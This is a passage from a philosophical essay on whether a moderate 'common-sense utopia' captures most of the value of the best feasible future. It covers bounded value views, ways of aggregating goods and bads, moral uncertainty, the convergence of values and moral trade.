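An easygoing view could instead apply the limit only to the difference humanity makes, not to the whole universe. The limit also has to be low enough for humanity to get close to it, or the view will again be nearly linear.

If there is a low limit on value, the efficiency premise matters much less, because a civilisation can make up for using its resources poorly by having more of them. A civilisation that settles 10²² stars and gets only 10⁻¹⁵ as much good from each as it could achieves as much as ten million stars at their best. If a single star at its best can produce half of all possible value, ten million are more than enough to reach that level.

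In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) criticise wanting to make a difference when this departs from wanting the world to be better. They describe Jon, who can help after a landslide in a neighbouring town. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon always prefers the situation in which he makes the larger difference, he has to hope that the landslide is severe.

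Jon can't choose how bad the landslide is, so his odd hope does no harm. The trouble gets worse when people are uncertain and also averse to risk in the difference they make. Greaves and colleagues show that such preferences can violate stochastic dominance. A bounded difference-making view has the same fault, as a small example shows. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either nothing or 4 units of good, at even odds, and humanity chooses between two projects:

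| | Good added if the rest is empty | Good added if the rest has 4 units | Possible totals for the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady project | 5 | 5 | 5 or 9 |
| Uneven project | 10 | 2 | 10 or 6 |

The uneven project gives even odds of a total of 6 or 10 units of value in the universe, and the steady one gives even odds of 5 or 9. Anyone who cares only about how good the universe is should choose the uneven project. But if a contribution of *x* units by humanity has value 1 − e^(−*x*/2), that value is 0.92 for the steady project and averages 0.81 for the uneven one.

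Greaves and colleagues also find that many people with these preferences can together undermine their shared goal. Suppose each of a thousand separate civilisations can either create 5 units of good for certain or take an even chance of creating 20 units or nothing. On the same curve, the safe option scores 0.92 and the risky one 0.50, so every civilisation chooses the safe option and together they create 5,000 units. If they had all taken the risk, the total would almost certainly have been close to 10,000.

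The essay *Better difference-making views* considers ways to repair these views. One is to stop using inaction as the baseline for measuring every difference. Another is to sort each option's possible results from best to worst before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which results of the two options would occur together. Sorting would fix the example above, because the uneven project's better result beats the steady project's better result, and its worse result beats the steady project's worse result. But most of the repairs let the comparison of two options depend on whether a third is available, and they could favour long shots even more than maximising expected value does.

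Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making preferences don't express benevolence, but they don't call such preferences immoral. Someone who values humanity's own achievements, as a parent values a child's, may not mind that her preferences aren't benevolent. She can still defend common-sense utopia, but not by claiming that it is nearly as good as possible for the universe.

### Whether to net goods against bads

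Even a low limit on humanity's contribution doesn't guarantee an easygoing view. Real civilisations contain bad things as well as good ones, and a bounded view needs a rule for combining them. Let *g* be the amount of good and *b* the amount of bad, in units such that one of each would cancel out on a linear view. Let *v*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/2) when *x* is positive, and let *v*(−*x*) = −*v*(*x*), so that bads count symmetrically. The two rules are:

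- *Separate summing*: apply the curve to goods and bads separately, then add the results. The value is *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*).
- *Joint summing*: subtract the bads from the goods, then apply the curve. The value is *v*(*g* − *b*).

The order of the steps can reverse the ranking of two futures:

| Future | Separate summing | Joint summing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods and 1 bad | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 5 goods and no bads | 0.92 | 0.92 |

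If we sum goods and bads separately, the single bad lies on the steep part of the curve and subtracts 0.39, while the sixth to tenth goods lie on the flat part and together add only 0.08. If we sum them jointly, the bad cancels the tenth good, which added 0.004.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate summing is the more natural rule, and they show that under it a tiny amount of suffering can greatly reduce a future's value. Suppose common-sense utopia around one star already has half of the greatest possible value, and a civilisation fills all 10²² stars but puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use. The same fraction of the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion would be four millionths of a cent. One part in 10²² is still a whole star's worth of bads, which subtracts half of the greatest possible value, so the civilisation's total can't exceed the other half, however good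 the rest of it is.

A star's worth of bads is a tiny proportion of the whole, but it could mean a hundred billion people whose lives are as bad as the lives in common-sense utopia are good. Someone might reasonably think that no amount of happiness elsewhere makes that acceptable. The result is still hard to believe, because it implies that preventing that suffering would be worth at least as much as filling every star after the first with happy people.

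Separate summing is hard on large futures but can be kind to small ones. Let *x* be the number of stars' worth of good, and let the curve be 1 − 2^(−*x*), so that one star's worth has a value of 0.5. Suppose every civilisation produces one unit of bad for each thousand units of good. Its value is then

2^(−*x*/1000) − 2^(−*x*).

The share of attainable value is about 0.50 for one star, peaks at 0.99 for ten stars, and falls to 0.001 for ten thousand. A common-sense utopia that keeps to its own star therefore has about half of the attainable value, while a civilisation spread across a galaxy has almost none. The view is fussy because so many likely futures are large and imperfect, but it gives no reason to think that a small and gentle future loses most of the attainable value.

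The balance shifts further if bads can outweigh any amount of good. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there is a meaningful limit on how bad things can get, since it always seems possible to make a dystopia twice as bad by making it bigger. Bounded views also have appalling implications near such a limit. On the curve with *v*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/2), a world with 20 bads and no goods has a value of −0.99995. With separate summing, adding a million more bads and a single good would improve it by 0.39. Joint summing has a different problem. It implies that we should prefer an even gamble between adding a million bads and cancelling the existing 20 over leaving the world as it is.

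If there is no limit on bads and they are summed separately from goods, a future is mostly great only if it has almost entirely eliminated bads. Under joint summing, a future with plenty of suffering can still come close to the upper limit on value, as long as it has a large enough surplus of good. This is the only easygoing combination that Moorhouse and MacAskill find, and they object to it for two further reasons.

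Moorhouse and MacAskill call the first problem scale tipping. A civilisation with a million goods and a million bads nets to zero, so it is no better or worse than extinction. Five more goods would raise its score to 0.92, which is nearly ideal, and five more bads would instead lower it to −0.92, which is nearly as bad as possible. Nobody would notice such a small change among two million items. In their own example, millions of galaxies of good and bad things cancel out, and adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the whole mostly great.

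Their other objection is that the view may favour human extinction. If the best future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, a one in 10,000 chance of the worst would cancel a near certainty of the best. The view would not favour extinction if aliens were likely to settle our part of the universe in our place and do worse with it.

A variable-value view can avoid the tipping, for instance by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that flattens as the population grows. When goods and bads almost cancel across millions of galaxies, average wellbeing is close to zero, and one more happy planet hardly changes it. But on this view the value of creating a person depends on how many others exist, and the limit still has to apply only to humanity's part of the universe. If the function doesn't flatten for populations with negative average wellbeing, the case for extinction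 also returns.

### Views that don't fit the scheme

All the views so far rank every pair of prospects. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "a very substantive assumption" and leave the alternative to later work. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that two options can be "on a par", neither better than the other nor equal. A person might think that common-sense utopia is clearly better than a 1% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, and clearly worse than a 95% chance. For all the chances in between, she might find neither prospect better. The utopia's value would then be somewhere between 0.01 and 0.95, and no more exact figure would be true. She could say neither that it loses most of the attainable value nor that it keeps most of it.

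The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not be transitive when populations differ in size. Two billion people with very good lives may seem better than one billion with slightly better lives, and three billion with lives slightly worse than those of the two billion may seem better still. Yet the one billion may seem better than the three billion. If all three judgements are correct, no scale from 0 to 1 can represent them, so there is no answer to what share of an optimised future's value a moderate one achieves.

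Many people also think that making people happy is good but creating happy people is not. On that view, a future is no worse merely because fewer people exist in it. Whether common-sense utopia is close to the best future then depends on how much better the lives of existing people could become. If they divided 10²² stars equally, each would have more than a trillion. Someone who thinks that a life can keep improving with ever more years and resources will still see an enormous loss in common-sense utopia, even though she gives no weight to creating new people.

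Another problem for such views is that nearly any choice that affects distant centuries also affects who is born, so a wonderful future and a mediocre one would contain different people. If creating happy people has no value, it is hard to explain why the wonderful future is better. Many who hold these views also count the misery of new people against creating them. Any misery in a large future then counts against it, and the happiness of new people can't offset it, which again makes extinction look attractive.

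On a rights-based view, people mainly owe it to one another not to kill, coerce or cheat, and failing to create someone wrongs no one. Common-sense utopia does very well on this view, because its members are free to do almost anything that harms no one. Supporters of this view may not rank futures at all. MacAskill suspects they will need something like a ranking, if only to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion slightly unhappy people. But a ranking that covers such obvious cases need not specify how much better a billion galaxies are than one. Supporters would object strongly if the utopia's people owned digital beings who had rights, so their approval depends on who counts as a person.

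Freedom and abundance also do not guarantee a mostly-great future on some other moral views, for reasons unrelated to size. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on most religious views it is a catastrophe that most people today follow the wrong faith or none. Many environmentalists see the destruction of ecosystems as a catastrophe, and opponents of abortion see the more than 70 million abortions a year the same way. Common-sense utopia, which restores the Earth's wild places, would satisfy some of these people but not others, because a society where people freely choose among many cultures may never settle on the true religion.

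### Uncertainty about which view is right

A person who is unsure which of these views is correct needs some way to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill take three utilitarian views, each with a probability of one third:

| Outcome | Unbounded (linear) | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
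| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The simplest method is to average across each row. Common-sense utopia then has a value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53, and so counts as mostly great.

They also compare two options. The *safety-focused option* has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The *upside-focused option* has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst. Their expected values are:

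| View | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded (linear) | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above only | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average | 0.53 | −333 |

The average strongly favours safety, almost entirely because of the −10,000 in one column. Averaging also counts a 1 as worth the same in every column, even though multiplying a whole column by a million would not change that column's moral view's ranking of any gamble.

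She could instead assume that the views agree about some other difference, such as the one between extinction and the worst future, or between the worst and the best. Either choice reverses the verdict:

| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Difference between extinction and the worst future | 0.27 | 0.37 |
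| Difference between the worst and the best future | 0.14 | 0.17 |

(The units differ from row to row, so only the comparison within a row means anything.)

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three methods because the methods depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On a linear view, the best feasible future was therefore more than a billion times better than people had thought, and saving a thousand lives was less than a billionth as large a fraction of its value. Anyone who always sets the best future at 1 would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about saving lives. It seems absurd that discovering more galaxies should make people ignore the view on which those galaxies matter most.

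One alternative, *variance normalisation*, starts from a fixed probability distribution over outcomes and rescales each view so that all views' values have the same variance across that distribution. No view then has higher stakes than another in general. With the numbers that Moorhouse and MacAskill chose, the safety-focused option scores slightly higher than the other.

That near tie depends on the distribution. If the four outcomes in the table are equally likely, the upside-focused option leads by 0.46 to 0.35. If instead the best future has a probability of 10%, common-sense utopia 40% and the worst future one in a million, with extinction making up the rest, the safety-focused option leads by 0.69 to −32. When very bad outcomes are rare, the values assigned by the view with no lower limit vary less, so the rescaling shrinks them less and a real 10% risk of disaster counts for far more.

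*Pairwise normalisation* compares the views two at a time and asks where they seem to agree:

1. The linear view and the view bounded above only both count bads without limit. They seem to agree on how bad the worst future is, so it should have the same value, −10,000, on both. This multiplies every number in the linear column by 10,000.
2. The two bounded views seem to agree about good futures, because the reasons for putting the upper limit in one place apply equally to both. Their numbers stay as they are.

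The best future is now worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on each of the two bounded views. Common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the linear view and 0.8 on each bounded view, so its value is similar on all three, but the further gain available beyond it is far larger on the linear view. The upside-focused option averages about 1,667 across the views, and the safety-focused option about 167. The upside-focused option still has the higher average even if the linear view has a probability of only 9% and the bounded views share the rest equally.

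There are two reasons to doubt the chain of comparisons. The linear view and the view bounded on both sides give the same numbers for three of the four outcomes, so one could just as naturally compare them directly and conclude that their stakes are equal, whereas the chain makes their stakes differ by a factor of 10,000. The chain also brings back fanaticism, because a view that most people think is probably false determines what one should do whenever the possible gains are large enough.

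Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusions here, but they suggest that, on both the variance and the pairwise methods, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view than on the others. If so, the linear view should count for more when all the options are better than extinction, and a person who is unsure which view is right should lean towards fussiness. They also mention the reply that, before anyone knew what the universe was like, a person with a linear view would have wanted most of her influence in the possible worlds where she could create the most value, perhaps an infinite amount. That would leave her with very little influence over decisions in this world.

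### Whether most plausible views are fussy

Moorhouse and MacAskill's survey shows that, contrary to a common view, a person can't defend common-sense utopia just by saying that value has a limit. She also has to say what the limit applies to, how high it is and how goods combine with bads, and several natural answers still lead to a fussy view.

It doesn't show that most plausible views are fussy. That depends on how believable each view is, and the number of families on each side is a poor guide because philosophers can divide views as finely as they like. Every family here has a serious defect. On linear views, a prospect that includes near-certain extinction can be better than paradise. Under separate summing, one bad star can outweigh nearly all the good ones. Joint summing has the tipping problem and conflicts with stochastic dominance. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the faults of joint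 summing as strong evidence against it. But if someone is more certain that the 0.001% gamble is worse than common-sense utopia than she is of any dominance principle, she can reasonably treat the conflict as evidence against dominance instead.

The survey also leaves out people who think some futures can't be compared, who see no value in creating new people, or who care more about rights than about total value. These views are common, and many who hold them would be content with common-sense utopia.

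A fussy view also need not imply a large loss in a moderate future. With separate summing, a view can be fussy about galactic civilisations and still give a small, kind society at least half of the attainable value. The strongest case for a large loss therefore rests on linear views and the many views that become nearly linear in a crowded universe. Even on those views, a mostly-great future might be likely, because the test for fussiness leaves out people who deliberately try to discover what is best and bring it about.

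## Whether people would come to want the same unfamiliar future

Even if very few possible futures are among the best, that is no obstacle to people who know which ones they are and want to bring one about. If reflection led almost everyone to the same accurate moral view, they would already want the same future, and no one would have to give anything up to agree. Even a dictator might then do well, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a surprising number of people who commented on their drafts believed this. If reflection instead leads people to different views, any future they share will be a compromise.

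The hope depends on a demanding kind of agreement, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. Most people with power have to reach the correct view of what makes a future good and care enough to act on it. They also have to want what is best *de dicto*, meaning whatever it turns out to be. Alice may help the poor and believe that this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, her motive is only *de re*, because she wants the particular thing she believes is best.

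### Why a better future might look strange

The best future might repel people at first sight, which would make them less likely to agree on it. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. He argues that a good future should affect us in the same way because it is better, not because it has some hidden flaw.

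Yudkowsky tested the idea by inventing a fictional world in which he would be out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. He believes strongly in science as public knowledge, so this world has no textbooks, and discussing science in public is rude, much like revealing the end of a film. To his surprise, the result attracted him more than any utopia he had proposed seriously. He suspected that he had designed his earlier proposals to reassure people who live in constant danger of death, and that they would be less suited to people without that fear. This is one author's reaction to his own fiction, and he warns that a world which fits a single person too well can be a trap.

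An essay on the blog Cold Takes, *visualizing utopia*, describes a similar trade-off. A utopia that consists of today's world plus a few specific changes is a clear improvement but doesn't inspire anyone, while one that isn't based on today's world at all sounds more perfect but also more frightening.

Strong optimisation gives a more general reason to expect the best future to seem strange. Hedonists and preference theorists mostly favour the same policies today, but they would want very different lives if technology let them pursue their ideals directly. As the hedonist's ideal life gets closer to undifferentiated bliss, it contains hardly any preferences, so it may get worse by the preference theorist's standard. If one of these views is right, people who hold the other will therefore find the best future alien.

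A shocking proposal isn't necessarily a good one. Yudkowsky calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" an annoying non sequitur, because the vast majority of possible changes make things worse. Suppose that one in a hundred proposed futures would be excellent, and that 90% of the excellent ones would shock us, along with 60% of the others. Learning that a proposal is shocking would then raise the chance that it is excellent from 1% to about 1.5%, while learning that it is comfortable would lower the chance to about 0.25%. On these invented numbers, Yudkowsky is right to be suspicious of comfortable utopias, but almost all shocking proposals still fall short of excellent.

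If what is good ultimately depends on what people care about, their horror at a future is some evidence against it. Franklin might be horrified by factory farms, and many people today would say he was right, but he might be just as horrified by changes they consider great improvements. His reaction alone doesn't distinguish the two, so he would have to hear the reasons for each change and see whether he still objected. Even that test has limits, because some reasons are hard to explain to someone from such a different time. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest imagining trying to explain to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE why online privacy matters.

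### Present agreement and past progress

Almost everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, and many moral disputes are really disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. One might conclude that people already share most of their values and will agree on the rest once they are better informed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that much of this agreement concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, and that some of it reflects social pressure to profess common views. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot in directions that differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but nearly two miles apart after a hundred miles. Future people could diverge much further than this comparison suggests, because some might stay human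 while others redesigned their own minds. But the comparison can't settle whether reflection converges, because it assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If moral arguments pull people towards the same view, longer reflection will bring them closer.

*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) explains the present agreement better, using an analogy from the writer Scott Alexander. On the San Francisco Bay Area's railway, the Red and Green Lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, moral systems agree about theft and charity because people built all of them to fit the same everyday judgements, but their conclusions differ widely in extreme cases. Classical utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering alike, have much in common with negative utilitarians,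 who want only to reduce suffering. Yet given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

Moral progress seems to offer better evidence of convergence, because it shows views changing over time. Over the past few centuries, most societies have turned against slavery and accepted equal rights for women. Democracy is now so widely respected that most undemocratic governments claim to be democratic. If people changed their minds because they became wiser and better educated, their moral views may continue to improve.

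However, modern people judge the past by modern values, so history unsurprisingly seems to them to have moved in the right direction. The change may also have had causes that won't last. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. Or they may have spread because they suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case the trend could stop once human labour has no economic value. A commenter on the essay *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* similarly suggests that societies condemned slavery once they were rich enough to do without it.

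Progress also looks less steady on some moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a total utilitarian has reason to regret smaller families. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. A total utilitarian could also object to mass imprisonment and to factory farming, which did not exist in 1900.

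Even if the progress is real, the process behind it may not solve the remaining problems. Women and enslaved people fought for their own rights, but chickens can't fight for theirs. A company could design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain. People who might have existed can't protest at never having been born. This is a strong objection because the largest questions about the far future concern these groups.

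*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* leaves room for partial convergence. It argues that reality settles some disputes, because people who pay attention abandon policies that fail. The Chinese government, for example, has urged Cuba to adopt market reforms. Consistency also rules out some combinations of beliefs. But neither facts nor consistency seems able to settle whether the joys of life outweigh its sorrows, so an empty universe and a flourishing one could each be a stable endpoint for people who had thought everything through.

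### If there are moral truths

Whether someone expects people's values to converge depends partly on what they think morality is. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if realism is true, people may not want to act on the moral truth, and if realism is false, there is little reason to expect people to agree.

They think convergence is more likely if realism is true, since there is then something for everyone to discover. But the truth may not be close to what people already want, and it may strike most of them as weird or even alien. On an *internalist* account of moral judgement, anyone who believes an act is wrong is to some extent motivated to avoid it. People might then avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests. On an *externalist* account, they could accept the truth and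 remain unmoved, like many people who believe they ought to give more to charity.

Superintelligent advisers might discover the truth sooner, but people would still have to want their advice. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. Someone buying a birthday present for her partner may suspect that centuries of ethical reflection would lead her to stop giving her partner's interests special weight, but she will probably buy the present anyway.

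A realist can question whether the moral truth would be so alien. Most realists treat moral intuitions as evidence, and if intuitions were very unreliable, nobody would have much reason to trust any moral view, including the view that the best future is a narrow target. This reply works well for everyday cases but less well for questions about galaxies of designed minds, because people's intuitions developed with little exposure to such questions and already conflict over them.

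Wealth could also reduce the conflict between morality and self-interest. Suppose a woman's own consumption *c* is worth ln *c* to her, and each dollar she gives away is worth a small fixed amount *a*. With wealth *W*, she maximises

ln *c* + *a*(*W* − *c*),

and she does so by keeping 1/*a* dollars, provided she has that much, and giving away the rest. If *a* is one millionth, she gives nothing until she has a million dollars. With a billion, she still keeps one million and gives away 99.9% of her wealth. Even a weak wish to do good would control most of the resources of a very rich society.

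The result depends on self-interested wants levelling off while altruistic ones do not. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that some selfish wants may never level off. A person might want as many blissful copies of himself as possible, a collection of galaxies, or more monuments than his rival. They estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, and some billionaires may be waiting to give later. The larger problem is that people who give most of their wealth to a cause may choose the wrong one.

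One form of realism could solve the problem of motivation. On this view, goodness is a property of certain conscious experiences, and anyone who has such an experience is inclined to believe that it is good. Beings with very different starting points could then discover the same value by having these experiences. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this view has some merit but that nobody should be confident of it.

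It is hard to tell whether people who come to value a new experience have discovered something or become addicted. Suppose that everyone who spends time in a machine that produces intense bliss comes to believe that such bliss is the highest good. They may have learned something others have missed, or the machine may have trained their brains to want more bliss. We should expect them to agree in either case. The best experiences might also be open only to minds unlike ours, just as a human would have to stop being human to know what it is like to be a bat. Most people could then never have the experience that was supposed to persuade them.

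### If there are none

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on *subjectivism*, the view that what is good, relative to a given person, depends on that person's own attitudes. In its simplest version, one outcome is better than another, relative to a person, if that person prefers it. People want different things (each wants their own comfort, for example), so a future society can't converge on everyone's preferences.

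A more plausible version appeals to what she would want under ideal conditions, for instance if she knew all the facts and reasoned without error. The truth is then less likely to be alien to her, because it comes from her own values. But other people's ideal selves might not agree with hers.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would come to want the same unfamiliar future, because ethics has many *free parameters*, questions that neither facts nor logic can answer. Even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree on which physical structures produce pleasure most efficiently and which of countless possible experiences are best. People with broader values would also have to agree on how to trade knowledge against happiness, and how quickly extra amounts of each lose their value. If two people have a 70% chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions, their chance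 of agreeing on all ten is only about 3%. Shared human preferences may make agreement on each question more likely, but those preferences didn't evolve to distinguish between kinds of bliss that no human has felt.

In an earlier essay on the limits of idealised values, Carlsmith argued that people face a deeper problem because they also have to choose how to idealise themselves. Idealisation seems to require full information, but a being that had it might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that are probably not conscious. Galaxy Joe says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but he can't explain why in terms the present Joe could understand. If no moral truth exists apart from what Joe would want, nothing outside the idealisation process can show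 whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

Joe could use his present attitudes to choose the right process, but they conflict with one another, and he may be wrong about which process to trust. He could use his ideal attitudes instead, but he would first need to know which process produces them. This is like choosing the best voting system by a vote that must already use that system. The order in which he learns things may also matter. If a novel with no false statements or bad logic turned most of its readers into egoists, an altruist would have to decide whether her ideal self had read it, and her answer might determine her ideal values.

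Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would want to fill the universe with helium or spend its resources on torturing cats. His possible selves could therefore agree on rejecting many futures while disagreeing about which is best. That much agreement could be enough on an easygoing view, but not on a fussy one.

MacAskill expects that, if different beings' values don't converge, his own reflective values are more likely to stay close to present common sense and less likely to require the galaxies' resources. This concession weakens this side of the dilemma, because someone with such values might disagree with everyone else about the ideal future and still regard many of their futures as good enough. The argument from free parameters shows that people's ideals would differ, but not that each person would lose most of what they care about as a result.

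### Whether other people's values are as foreign as a machine's

Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile was about machines. The standard example is a "paperclipper", an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning would not apply to other humans. The title extends his idea of "deep atheism", which Nielsen (2025) describes in *Notes on deep atheism* as a fundamental distrust of the universe rather than simple disbelief in God.

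The argument about machines is roughly that two sets of values can recommend much the same actions in familiar circumstances, but a powerful agent searches a far larger range of possibilities, where the arrangement that scores highest on one set may score no better than a random one on the other. Failed predictions correct an agent's false beliefs, but nothing corrects its goals in the same way. On this argument, the agent can therefore end up with almost any goals as it resolves the conflicts among those it has.

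Carlsmith points out that no step in the argument is specific to machines. People also have conflicting motives, and how they resolve them depends on small details of their lives. Some of his friends would welcome endless repetition of one excellent experience, or a life of bliss inside a machine, both of which Yudkowsky uses as examples of futures that have lost nearly all their value. Utilitarians might split into factions that each wanted to fill the universe with a slightly different kind of pleasure. Taken to its limit, the argument would lead a person to distrust everyone else, and then her own future self, who might be permanently changed by reading a book or falling in love.

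Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many humans would do far better than a paperclipper, but he regards the convergence of human values as a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. He also thinks much of the danger comes from imagining one agent with total control, which people have never had to trust one another with. A reader's comment on the essay argues that if every powerful being with different values made the world worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, since each newcomer reduces our share of power. But few people would prefer a world of 800 million people to one of eight billion for that reason.

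Human bodies, brains and upbringings have far more in common with one another than with a machine's design. Whether they have enough in common for people to want the same future depends on how precisely people have to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three possibilities: almost nobody converges, humans converge with one another but not with aliens or machines, or a wide range of beings converge. They find the second the least likely, though many people believe it. They argue that if people must converge on a very specific future, shared biology is too weak to make all humans do so, and anything strong enough, such as a decisive argument, should work on other minds too. This reasoning is sound if the agreement has to be exact. If people only have to find one another's ideals tolerable, shared biology may well be enough.

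Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, is more pessimistic. He thinks that even if human values of some kind keep control of the far future, the result probably won't be a utopia, partly because people's ideas of utopia differ greatly. Paul Christiano is more hopeful. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he guesses that a future shaped by humanity's long-term interests, with successful bargaining, would be worse than one shaped by his own values by perhaps a factor of 10, but probably not by a factor of 1,000. He sympathises with other people's hopes for the far future, and he notices that people's concern tends to become more universal as their basic needs are met. He admits that he is generalising mostly from academics and intellectuals. Even his optimistic guess gives the shared future only about a tenth of the value of the one he would choose, well below the half that a mostly-great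 future needs.

### A great future that nobody aims at

Perhaps society could reach the best future without people agreeing about the good, or even caring about it. Flight evolved more than once without being designed, because it helped animals to reproduce. Similarly, if some other force reliably pushes society towards the best future, arriving there wouldn't be a coincidence.

Christiano tells two stories about why the future might be good. In the first, people whose lives matter morally act out of self-interest and bargain their way to a world that is good to live in. In the second, some people have altruistic values like his own and use their influence to create a valuable world. Someone who expects self-interest to make the future good should work today to keep markets and governments functioning well, while someone who relies on altruists should care more about what future people value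 and how much influence the altruists have.

The history of wealth seems to support the self-interest account. Very few people have ever tried to make the whole world rich, but it is far richer than it was a few centuries ago because people who wanted money for themselves found they could get it by trading with others. If people similarly learn what is good for them and cooperate to get it, their combined efforts might produce a world close to the best possible one.

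Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could work if the value of a future is the total of everyone's wellbeing and good experiences reveal their own value to whoever has them. People looking for the best life for themselves would then discover the same experiences that an impartial altruist would want for them. Without both assumptions, the comparison with wealth has several weaknesses:

- People can easily see what money is for, but they may not know what is ultimately good for them. If hedonism is correct, many will still refuse to turn themselves into machines for producing pleasure.
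- Wealth belongs to people who exist, while much of the value of a large future would belong to people who don't yet exist.
- Self-interest can lead people to create bad lives, such as those of mistreated digital servants.
- Some things may be good without being good for anyone, such as wild nature or beauty.

Christiano, whose own view is roughly linear, gives similar reasons for doubting the self-interested story. He adds that productive beings need not be happy. A competitive economy might fill with machines that feel nothing, or with minds that crave survival but never enjoy it, and self-interest would give them no reason to change.

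Other goals might still produce good things as by-products. Almost any ambitious civilisation will acquire knowledge, build remarkable things and satisfy many of its members' preferences. If these are good in themselves, the future could be very good in absolute terms. But people produce less of something when they want it only as a means to something else. For example, someone who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

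Christiano therefore puts most of his hope in altruists. He suspects that they would create most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. To do so, they would have to get more than 99 times as much good from each unit of resources as everyone else does. On a linear view, the future as a whole would then achieve less than 2% of the attainable value, because even altruists who used their 1% perfectly would contribute only 1%, and everyone else together would add less than that.

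Christiano expects altruists to end up with a much larger share, because he thinks natural selection favours patience. People who care about the far future save more, may have more children, and use their political influence to shape later institutions. Caring about others needn't hold them back, for the same reason that a civilisation that wants happy lives can keep pace with one that only wants to expand. On this account, over a thousand years, preferences about one's own near future lose out to preferences about society's long-run future, and he believes the long-run preferences are mostly altruistic.

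*Should we expect the future to be good* (2024), a paper on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, replies that patient people can also be fanatics. It models the competition with a standard equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share of the population grows when the group spreads faster than average. Patient altruists start with 1% of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5, while people who care only about the near term grow at a rate of 1. With no other groups, the altruists make up about 60% of the population after ten units of time and eventually almost all of it. If the model also includes fanatics who start with 0.2% and grow at a rate of 1.8, the altruists' share peaks at just over 20% and then declines, while the fanatics' share keeps rising.

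The paper concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever, but it isn't obvious that altruists would always grow faster than every rival either. Altruists may also hesitate to take drastic action, because they worry more about causing a disaster. Selection also takes time, so patient people gain little from it if others make the decisive choices about the future early. Selection for patience gives some reason to expect long-term values to gain influence, but it doesn't determine which ones.

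## What compromise costs each side

People who never come to agree about what is best have to fight over the future or share it. They can divide the resources, so that each group does what it likes with its own galaxies but gets only its share. They can blend their goals by putting the same resources to a use that all of them value, which can give every group more than dividing would if a suitable use exists. Or they can agree to accept the result of a procedure such as voting, which may lead to either of these outcomes or give everything to the largest group.

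How much a group loses by sharing also depends on what it would get otherwise. A group that was certain to control the whole universe loses half of it in an equal split. If the group instead had an even chance of getting everything or nothing, its expected share was already half, so the split removes the risk without reducing that share.

### Trades between people with different morals

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty in poor countries, but eats meat because he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the sacrifice without the deal, yet each thinks the result is better than before.

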